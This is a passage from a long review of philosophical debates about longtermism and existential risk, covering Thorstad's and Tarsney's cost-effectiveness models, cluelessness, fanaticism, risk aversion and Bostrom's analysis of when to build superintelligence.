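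Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that faster growth usually improves the odds of long-term survival. If risk depends on the level of technology, stopping at a dangerous level means facing the same danger until disaster comes, while moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. The argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing each technology instead of living with it, because faster progress then brings the dangerous experiments forward without necessarily making them safer.

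### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates. He starts with Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by 10<sup>-8</sup> would be worth a hundred million lives. This cut is harder to achieve than it sounds because it applies to the cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk must be below about two in a million per century, which is about 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' estimates for this century. People today can control, at best, the risk in their own century and a few later ones. Keeping risk low after that would depend on tens of millions of generations they cannot supervise.

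The next mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything that a programme doesn't address. Thorstad takes a published estimate, by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, of what it would cost to reduce biological risk by 1% with $250 billion of spending. On one of their three methods the cost is $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Adding a total risk of 20% per century, and then limiting the benefit to this century's biological risk, changes the result:

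| Cost per year of life saved | 20% total risk | 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk falls in every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk falls in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. By this method, pandemic spending is less cost-effective than those programmes even at 1% total risk, unless the protection it provides lasts.

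Finally, Thorstad objects that longtermists estimate how many people the Earth could support instead of how many are likely to live on it. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and many demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate was 10<sup>14</sup>. Groups with large families might eventually reverse the decline, but Thorstad notes that their birth rates are falling too and that children often don't share their parents' preference for large families.

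He also tests a much more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which people begin spreading to the stars within a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, preventing extinction beats global health spending if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. If each new settlement takes a thousand years to fill up before sending out its own settlers, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

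### Dangers that come only once

Constant risk is a strong assumption. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, points out that an annual risk of 0.1%, the figure in the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. He thinks this chance is much too low, partly because nobody knows the true rate. One economist thought 0.1% was at least ten times too high. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01% should put humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

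Some dangers also come from a transition that happens only once. Rendall argues that if people survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, they need not face the same test every century. If humanity had to pass three such tests, each with a 20% chance of extinction, it would have a 51% chance of passing them all, whereas a 20% risk in every century would leave it no chance of lasting for ever. A partial answer in Thorstad's paper is that future technology will probably be far more powerful than today's. If new tests keep arriving, they add up to a continuing risk, so Rendall's reply works only if dangerous inventions eventually run out or if passing one test makes the later ones much easier.

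### Is a small chance of lasting safety enough?

Rendall estimates a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and admits that this is only his own judgement. Many longtermists think a much lower probability would be enough to make the stakes high. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases.

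Whether this is enough depends on how safe the later period would be. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% and a 1% chance that it falls after two centuries. If it falls to 0.1%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 0.26 centuries on average, hardly more than the 0.1 centuries in the Simple Model. If it falls to one in a million, the average is 160 centuries. The chance of this safer future would have to be below about 1 in 160,000 for it to add less than 0.1 centuries.

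The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar calculation in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there, the value of preventing a catastrophe falls by a factor of 100. That makes little difference to someone who starts with 10<sup>52</sup> future lives. A commenter, mhendric, replied that the case for longtermism now depends on a technology that can remove all other risks, which people who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to expect.

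Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". In a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he says that its users assign a probability without giving evidence for it. Anyone could just as easily propose a "time of carols", in which people spend the whole future tied up and listening to Christmas songs, a scenario he would give a probability below 10<sup>-100</sup>. The time of perils is less silly, but the version that produces enormous values requires risk to be very high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10<sup>-15</sup>.

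Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular figure. He added that Thorstad's original paper had called the arguments for a time of perils only "inconclusive". This is a fair criticism of the paper, because weak arguments for a claim don't by themselves show that it is almost impossible. But the expected value argument still needs some basis for the figure it uses.

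Two commenters on Thorstad's 2022 post tried to supply one. The first argued that a return to low risk is no stranger than permanently high risk, because risk was low for most of history and anyone who thinks it is high now has already accepted one surprising change. The second replied that most simple patterns, such as steady trends and rare sudden jumps, predict that high risk will continue. The first then conceded that this might justify being 90% to 99.9% sure that lasting safety won't come, but not much surer. Even at 99.9%, a 10% cut in risk would be worth about 16 centuries in the one-in-a-million version.

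Thorstad's broader strategy is to make longtermists "shed zeroes". Each time they defend a doubtful claim by giving it a small probability, longtermist causes lose some of their advantage over others. On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of the future's size, pandemic spending does 8,000 times as much good as spending on bednets, so two independent 1% probabilities would wipe out its lead. Spending on AI does 40 million times as much good and would keep its lead after three such probabilities, but not four. However, the low estimate may already include some of these doubts, and applying them again would count them twice.

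## The case that distant effects cannot be foreseen

Events other than a later catastrophe could also undo good work done now. If humanity went extinct and another civilisation took its place, it would hardly matter from then on whether anyone had tried to prevent the extinction. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney includes both kinds of event in two models and asks how rare they would have to be for money spent on the distant future to do more good than money spent on people alive today.

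Tarsney's example is a grant of $1 million. If it pays for vitamin A supplements, at about $3,000 per life, it saves 333 people, who gain 10,000 years of healthy life in total. If it pays for research on pandemics, it slightly raises the chance that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now. To estimate by how much, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise that chance by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for all thousand years. The grant buys 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup>. He thinks the true figure is probably much higher, but he wants the test to be hard.

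### Two models of a fading effect

After the first thousand years, events that cancel the grant's effect happen at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, so the benefit in that year counts for only that fraction of its full value. If *p* is the increase in the chance of survival and *V*(*t*) is the value of having a civilisation in year *t*, the grant is worth:

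*p* × ∫ *V*(*t*) *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t*

In the steady state model, people never leave the solar system, and civilisation produces six billion years of healthy life every year for up to 500 million years. Multiplying six billion by *p* gives an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years per year. At that rate, the grant needs about 83 million years to match the 10,000 healthy years from vitamin A, so *r* has to be below 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney finds this requirement extremely demanding. Even without catastrophes, the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed that limit.

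In the cubic growth model that Thorstad tested, people start spreading to the stars in a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. Because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, settlers reach about 92,000 stars in the first 10,000 years and 92 million in the first 100,000. Under this model, the grant beats the health programme if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century.

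The table gives the value of the grant as a multiple of what the same money achieves through health programmes:

| Cancelling events per year | People stay in the solar system | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

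The bleak results for the solar system depend heavily on the value of *p*, which Tarsney deliberately set too low. He mentions a rough estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point, which would make *p* one in ten million. The threshold rises in proportion to *p*, so on that estimate the grant would be the better option even if cancelling events occurred at a rate of 6% a year.

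### The effect of not knowing

Nobody knows the rate of cancelling events or whether people will ever settle other stars. Someone who maximises expected value has to average over the possibilities, and the average favours longtermism. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of settlement and, if it happens, a one in a thousand chance that the rate is no higher than one in a million a year. Those two small chances make the grant worth 47 times as much as the health programme. If there is also a one in a million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running simulated minds, and a one in a hundred chance that they travel at 80% of the speed of light, the grant is worth 160 billion times as much as the health programme.

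However, the 47-fold advantage depends on two unlikely assumptions and on the grant itself preventing extinction. The probability of all three is 10<sup>-6</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup>, or one in 50 quintillion. An anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper thought the simulated minds might have a probability as low as 10<sup>-1000</sup>, in which case they would add nothing. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but accepts that he can't prove it.

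He thinks longtermism survives the challenge for people willing to base their choices on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. For others, it may depend on claims that are plausible but far from obvious, such as that *p* is nearer one in ten million and that settlement is more likely than not. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions. With one cancelling event every 100,000 years, the grant does 99% of its good within the first million years.

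In the models, preventing extinction does better than improving laws or values, because a later government can repeal a good law passed today, or pass it if nobody does so now. But if civilisations drift between good and bad periods, saving one might have permanent effects that are worth almost nothing on average. Tarsney doubts this, since the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly, but he thinks the possibility deserves more study.

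He attributes the difficulty more to a lack of knowledge than to a lack of power. Ordinary people don't know what the world's leaders should do. If one of them knew the true chances of every outcome, that person could write the leaders a book of instructions and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

### When unknown effects cancel out

In both models the grant can only make survival more likely. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are rarely justified in being so confident about the overall results of their actions. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the worry with Johann Kühberger, who is said to have rescued Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

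Much smaller acts could matter as much. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when the two of them get in other people's way, and those people delay others. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child and their descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

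Some earlier philosophers compared distant effects to ripples on a pond, which soon become too small to notice. Greaves replies that the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects will not actually balance out, either. If an action has a million independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will on average be about 800 above or below zero. A foreseeable benefit of 1 would be trivial by comparison.

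But a decision has to rely on expected effects, and the distant ones do cancel. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past her. We have no reason to think either outcome more likely, so we should give them equal probability, and the expected value of helping is just the value of getting her safely across. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

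Lenman objected that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. A person who knows only that someone will pick a book off a shelf could divide the possibilities into red and not red, giving red a probability of one half, or into ten colours, giving it one tenth. Greaves concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but argues that it must apply sometimes because medical statistics depends on similar assumptions. She argues that the matching stories about the old lady are as clear a case as any. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

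### When there are reasons on both sides

Complex cluelessness arises when people have some reason to think that an action's distant effects will be good, some reason to think they will be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's main example is malaria nets. Charity evaluators count the children's lives that the nets save but leave out the effect on population size, which may rise because more children survive or fall because parents who expect their children to live have fewer of them. Experts also disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. If foreign donors pay for health care, citizens may also put less pressure on their own governments to provide it.

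We can't assume that the good and bad effects of a change in population cancel out, because the arguments that the world has too many people are quite different from the arguments that it has too few. The same is true of economic growth, because the hope that it will shorten a dangerous period and the fear that it will bring AI sooner rest on different arguments.

Suppose a donation saves a child, which counts as 1, and has later effects worth either +20 or −20. If the chance that the later effects are good is 50%, they cancel out on average and the donation has an expected value of 1. At 55% the expected value is 3, and at 45% it is −1. So a donor who can't tell whether 45% or 55% is closer to the truth doesn't know whether to give.

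Mogensen thinks that a single precise probability would misrepresent what such a donor knows. A rational person might instead hold a set of probabilities, here from 45% to 55%. He then considers the maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Giving is better than not giving at 55% and worse at 45%, so the rule permits either. Any extra benefit would settle the choice between two exactly equal options, but if the direct benefit of the nets rises from 1 to 1.5, the expected value of giving still ranges from −0.5 to 3.5, and the rule still permits either.

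Mogensen applies this to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Malaria nets save a child's life for less than that. Yet he argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good and counts every distant effect need not prefer the nets. His argument casts as much doubt on the charities that longtermists use for comparison as on their own causes. A donor who wants to keep funding malaria nets for their proven benefits needs a further reason to set distant effects aside.

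Mogensen acknowledges a flaw in the maximality rule. Suppose one option is worth 10 under one probability assignment and 0 under another, a second is worth 0 and 10, and a third is worth 4 under both. The third is never the best, but the rule permits it because neither alternative beats it under both assignments. Greaves raises a more general doubt. Choosing a career, having children and going to war all involve reasons on both sides with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people decide without feeling paralysed. Either donors should be less troubled too, or something else explains their discomfort.

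Greaves and MacAskill reply that spending on AI safety differs from helping the old lady because it has an intended effect. They think it is too pessimistic to insist that the work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which the spending does less good than buying malaria nets, though they are less sure of this than of their claim about a single best estimate.

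Much depends on that judgement, even on their own figures. On their most restricted estimate of the future's size, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives and $100 spent on nets saves 0.025. Suppose that AI spending could do either that much good or as much harm. Its expected benefit exceeds the near-term benefit of nets if the chance of doing good is above 50.0125%. But at 49%, each $100 leads to an expected loss of two lives. On their main estimate, the future is ten billion times larger, and the expected loss grows by the same factor. A larger future can make up for a small chance of success, but not for being unable to tell whether the spending does good or harm.

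### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Some of the most important effects of a decision may be ones that nobody considers. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could perhaps have done the most for later centuries by hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions. That idea would not have occurred to them, and they might instead have tried to spread Christianity, possibly by violence.

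Greaves and MacAskill don't think that being unaware of some outcomes and options calls for a different way of making decisions. People can include a catch-all outcome in their calculation to cover everything they haven't thought of. The best option may be one that nobody has imagined, but the case for strong longtermism needs only one known option that does enough good.

Any value given to the catch-all is close to arbitrary, because nobody can describe what is in it. By contrast, someone unsure who will win an election can at least describe each result and say how good it would be. Setting the catch-all's value to zero assumes that unknown benefits and harms balance, and a single discovery can upset that balance. For example, someone could sensibly want to build a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, to protect people from pandemics and asteroids, until they learned that it might pursue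 aims of its own.

The difficulty of foreseeing distant effects matters little for everyday decisions, because a pill for a headache works whether or not anyone has considered its effects over the next million years. It becomes serious for people who try to count every effect on everyone who will ever live. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, since that has unknown effects too. If the problem leaves every comparison between actions undecided, concern for the distant future gives no more reason to work on AI safety than to spend the time with one's family.

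Past surprises might help people estimate a project's value. If new considerations have usually counted against similar projects, people should lower their estimate, and if they have counted for and against about equally, people can keep it. But this requires a record of similar projects, and nobody has one for attempts to shape the next million years.

### Can people wait until they know more?

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the effects of some decisions fade, but they argue that the effect of preventing extinction does not. If every current project is too uncertain, they propose that society pay for research or save the money instead.

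Research can be worth paying for even if the projects it studies are not yet worth funding. Suppose the donor's gift will have later effects of +20 or −20, with equal probability. If a study could predict which with 60% accuracy, the donor could give only after a favourable result. Leaving aside the direct benefit, the expected gain would be 0.5 × (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20), or 2, compared with zero for giving without the study.

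Saving the money requires a fund that outlives its founders, like the one Texas has kept for its schools since 1854. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 90% chance of a future government misusing such a fund within a century comes to only about 2% a year, and investment returns could exceed that.

Both options are better answers to the charge that nobody can affect the distant future than to complex cluelessness. The donor has to know that the study is right more than half the time, and there is little record of long-term forecasts to learn this from. A larger fund also does more harm if its trustees choose badly. Research and saving are good bets for someone who expects knowledge to improve, but they don't help someone who doubts that people will ever be able to tell good distant effects from bad ones.

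### How many decisions pass the test

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that long-term effects may decide what is best in a few cases and asks how many such cases there are. Some longtermists think there are a great many, and one has suggested that even the choice of topics at dinner should serve the distant future. Thorstad looks for decisions in which the best option is also one of the best for the long term and has expected long-term benefits larger than the short-term effects of any other option. He gives three reasons to expect few such decisions.

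Large, lasting effects are usually very unlikely. If the long-term effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, the chance of saving more than fifty lives is below one in a million. The chance of saving billions is too small to affect the average. Thorstad supports this with historical studies in which even heavy bombing of cities left little measurable trace after a few decades.

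Good and bad effects also tend to offset each other when evidence is poor. Thorstad borrows a formula for adjusting noisy forecasts. Someone who starts with no idea whether an action will help or harm should multiply the forecast by 1/(1 + *E*/*U*), where *E* is the variance of the forecasting errors and *U* is the variance of the actual effects. If *E* is 99 times *U*, a forecast of 100 lives saved should be reduced to one. Few experts will make any forecast for centuries ahead, and the value of a whole society is harder to predict than a single quantity such as deaths from malaria.

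Finally, people can choose only among options they know about. There may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment for blindness, on the right days, would change the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 can't find them. The donor's actual choice is between half a dozen charities.

Thorstad thinks the search for dangerous asteroids may avoid all three problems, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress knew of a workable programme. He calculates that even if the future holds only 10<sup>13</sup> lives, the survey cost about $7 for each life it saved, but his inputs give a figure of $42,000. He assumes one large impact every 6,000 centuries, a one in a million chance that it would kill everyone, and a cost of $70 million for a century of protection. The expected number of lives saved is therefore 10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 6,000 ÷ 1,000,000,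 or about 1,700. The resulting cost per life is ten times that of malaria nets, even assuming that a warning would always be enough to prevent extinction. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the two cost about the same. So even his best example beats malaria nets only if the future is fairly large or an impact is more dangerous than he assumes.

He is more doubtful about work on AI and engineered pandemics, where evidence is scarcer and efforts can backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry safer, but may instead have helped pay for dangerous systems. He argues that longtermists must show, for each decision, that such work avoids these problems, though he doesn't claim to have refuted the case for it.

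His assumption that unknown effects are roughly balanced may be too optimistic if harm is easier to do than good, as Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but they hardly ever get the chance to save as many. A body or a society works only while many conditions hold at once, so removing one of them can ruin it, while there are far fewer ways to improve it.

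That claim is about what people are able to do, so it doesn't follow that well-meant projects usually make the future worse. Drivers are able to hurt people, for example, but nearly all get home without doing so. The claim does favour guarding against destruction, which a small group could cause, over ambitious plans to improve a civilisation permanently, which many people would have to get right.

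## The case that huge expected values should not decide what we do

In one of Tarsney's calculations, a pandemic grant was worth 47 times as much as a health programme, but the gain depended on a one in 50 quintillion chance. Many people would choose the health programme even if they accepted all of Tarsney's numbers. They object to fanaticism, the view that even the tiniest chance of a benefit outweighs a certain good if the benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill count this objection among the strongest against their position, according to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a post on the EA Forum.

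### Where a series of good bets leads

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and the chance by 0.999, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold. After about 700 swaps, the ticket is as likely to fail as to work. After 50,000, its chance of working is below one in 10<sup>21</sup>, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

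Each swap looks sensible, but the whole series looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept one of three awkward results:

- Recklessness: for any certain good, an arbitrarily tiny chance of something large enough is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: sometimes a slightly less likely prize is no better, however much larger it is.
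- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

They concentrate on the first two. Timidity has consequences that are hard to accept, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer alters it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. That is surely an improvement. The engineer repeats the change, each time multiplying the usual result by ten and reducing the rare one by one life. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the last machine must be better than the first, but a timid theory can deny that it is.

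Timid theories also make the value of an action depend on places it cannot affect. If value has an upper limit, for example, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty might add almost no value, just because life went very well long ago in a remote galaxy. Timidity about suffering seems even harder to defend, since an extra year of agony doesn't appear to matter less when it follows many others.

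Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. A reckless person who had just played would therefore swap the winnings, however large, for another go. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas find both sets of problems serious and don't say which to accept.

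Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that avoiding fanaticism in every case requires giving up a very plausible principle. One such principle is that any outcome, however good or bad, could be better or worse. Rejecting it brings back the upper and lower limits on value.

### Ignoring very small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is that people live only once. A person who keeps taking one-in-a-trillion bets will almost certainly lose them all, although a gambler with unlimited time would eventually win one.

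*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) replies that this matters less in morality than in planning one's own life. How well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots should eventually succeed. This is a fair answer for chances of one in a million, but not for one in 50 quintillion, because only about 100 billion people have ever lived. Bets on human survival also all depend on what happens to the same world, so they don't average out as separate bets would.

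Wilkinson's better argument is that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, so the feeling that a chance is too small to matter is weak evidence that it is. In one study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. Mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

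It is also hard to say which chances to ignore. Any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail, so a rule that ignores every improbable outcome would ignore everything. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the extremes, except to break ties. The extremes are outcomes so good or so bad that the chance of anything at least that extreme is below a threshold. But then a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. And if the threshold is one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough benefit can still outweigh any certain good.

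Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to believe than the alternatives. He also argues that people who reject it may have to find out what happened in ancient Egypt before they can rank their options today, and may have to rank two options one way while knowing they would rank them differently if they learned more. Russell (2021) is less convinced. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, he finds that the general principles behind these two arguments conflict with fanaticism itself, although narrower versions of the principles support it.

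### Are the chances really so small?

The tiny probability in this debate is usually the difference that one donor makes to the chance of existential catastrophe. Few people in the debate think the catastrophe itself is a one-in-a-trillion possibility. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. A donor might reasonably treat that as nothing, but if ten million donors each keep their $100 for this reason, the programme loses the whole $1 billion.

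The repaired rule wouldn't require them to keep it back, because it depends on how likely an outcome is, not on how much one person changes that likelihood. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe is a hundred times the threshold of one in 100,000, so it counts, and so does a small reduction in it. The rule would exclude improbable kinds of future, such as one in which settlers surround stars with computers running simulated minds, which Tarsney gives a one in a million chance. The philosopher Petra Kosonen also argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, as another forum post, *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, explains.

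So the charge of fanaticism is strong against any argument that depends on 10<sup>45</sup> digital minds, but much weaker against Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. That estimate leaves out space and digital minds, yet it still puts the good done by AI spending at 4,000 times that of spending on bednets.

### Caution about a future that could go badly

A person can take every probability seriously and still refuse to maximise expected value because they are averse to risk. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024) that morality permits people to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and may require it. Someone who does this might not want to prolong human history, since a long future could be miserable.

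He relies on a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. One starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied not by the probability *p* of doing at least that well but by a function of it, *r*(*p*). For a cautious person, *r*(*p*) might be *p*<sup>2</sup>. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a vast happy future worth +1,000 and a 0.1% chance of a vast miserable one worth −1,000, and that anything else, including extinction, is worth roughly 0 by comparison:

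- expected value: 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.001 × 1,000 = +9
- cautious value: −1,000 + 0.999<sup>2</sup> × 1,000 + 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 1,000 = −1.9

The happy future is ten times as likely as the miserable one, yet the cautious person would still prefer certain extinction, which has a value of 0. Pettigrew adds that people who choose on behalf of others should lean towards the attitudes of the more cautious among them. He doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude instead that something is wrong with the longtermists' theory of value, or with judging actions only by their results, but he takes no side.

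The example depends on both vast futures being unlikely. If their chances were 60% and 6%, the same ten-to-one ratio, the cautious value would be +244. Pettigrew's argument is therefore strongest where longtermists rely on a small chance of an enormous future.

Greaves and MacAskill have said that caution should strengthen their case, because their programmes guard against disaster. That is true if extinction is the worst thing that could happen, but in Pettigrew's cases it isn't. Zhao gives a more general reply in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. He asks people to think of each decision as part of a long series, and argues that all but the most risk-averse would want every choice in the series to maximise expected value. This is persuasive for charitable gifts whose results are independent, since bad luck tends to even out, but humanity has only one future, so there is no series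 in which successes could offset failures.

A cautious person could still be a longtermist, but with different priorities. In the example, removing the 0.1% chance of misery raises the cautious value by 2, while doubling the chance of the happy future raises it by only 0.3. It therefore makes sense for this person to work on preventing the worst futures, which is closer to MacAskill's concern with how well a surviving civilisation goes than to Bostrom's concern with survival.

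### Counting only people who exist

The astronomical numbers disappear if only people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, matter morally. Bostrom considered this view in 2003. If nobody now alive would live long enough to benefit from space settlement, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people. That is 240 billion years of life, which he thought comparable to the toll of poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, reducing existential risk would be very important but would not override everything else.

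Preventing extinction might even remain the better purchase. With eight billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 3.2 billion years of life in expectation. If that costs $100 billion, as in the rough estimate that Tarsney mentions, each year of life costs about $31. The best health programmes spend about $100 for each year of life they save. On these figures, preventing extinction is about three times as good as funding those programmes, rather than billions of times as good, and a modest error in the cost would reverse the order.

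Bostrom added that there might be at least a 1% chance that some people alive now will survive to enjoy the wealth of space, if technology halts ageing soon enough. They might live for billions of subjective years. But every delay in that technology means that more of them die before it arrives. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will go on dying of old age.

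Bostrom (2026) returned to this trade-off more than two decades later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligent medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

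Waiting might make the launch safer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the present death rate (1/40 a year), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p* the initial risk and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about nine years, and launching then has a 19% chance of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 5%, the formula gives a negative delay, which means it is best to launch at once.

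In Bostrom's earlier argument, from 2003, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. Here, after those nine years, one more year of work would cut the risk by almost two points, but that isn't worth the delay, because the people who would die during that year count but the generations that extinction would prevent do not.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for people who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and for faster safety progress once researchers can study the actual system. In these models, the best choice is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He writes that the analysis supports no particular policy. A badly run pause could, for example, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries.

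Some readers thought the disclaimer was inadequate. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the calculation as general support for acceleration. The author replied that he wouldn't endorse this moral stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. Even as one part, it shows how much the case for patience depends on people who do not yet exist.

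### One strong claim against many faint ones

Another objection is to adding up different people's claims. Many people think a doctor should save one life instead of curing any number of mild headaches, because nobody with a headache has as strong a claim as the person who is dying. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Emma Curran applies this reasoning to future people and concludes that most of their claims on us are extremely weak.

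In Greaves and MacAskill's example, spending $1 billion on AI safety gives any given future person an extra one-in-100,000 chance of living. For someone who would live 80 years, that is worth about seven hours of life. The same money spent on bednets would save 250,000 people from dying of malaria. Anyone who compares claims one at a time must favour the 250,000, however many future people stand to gain seven hours each. Curran thinks it makes little difference to consider instead what each person would gain if the project succeeded. Each would gain a whole life, but we would have to discount that claim by the small probability of success.

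Ordinary public health is a problem for this argument. Nobody knows in advance which children a bednet will save, so each child who receives one also gets only a small reduction in risk. If that reduction is one in 500, the net is worth about two months of life to each child, not 80 years. That is still about 200 times more than seven hours, but the comparison is no longer between a dying child and a trivial benefit.

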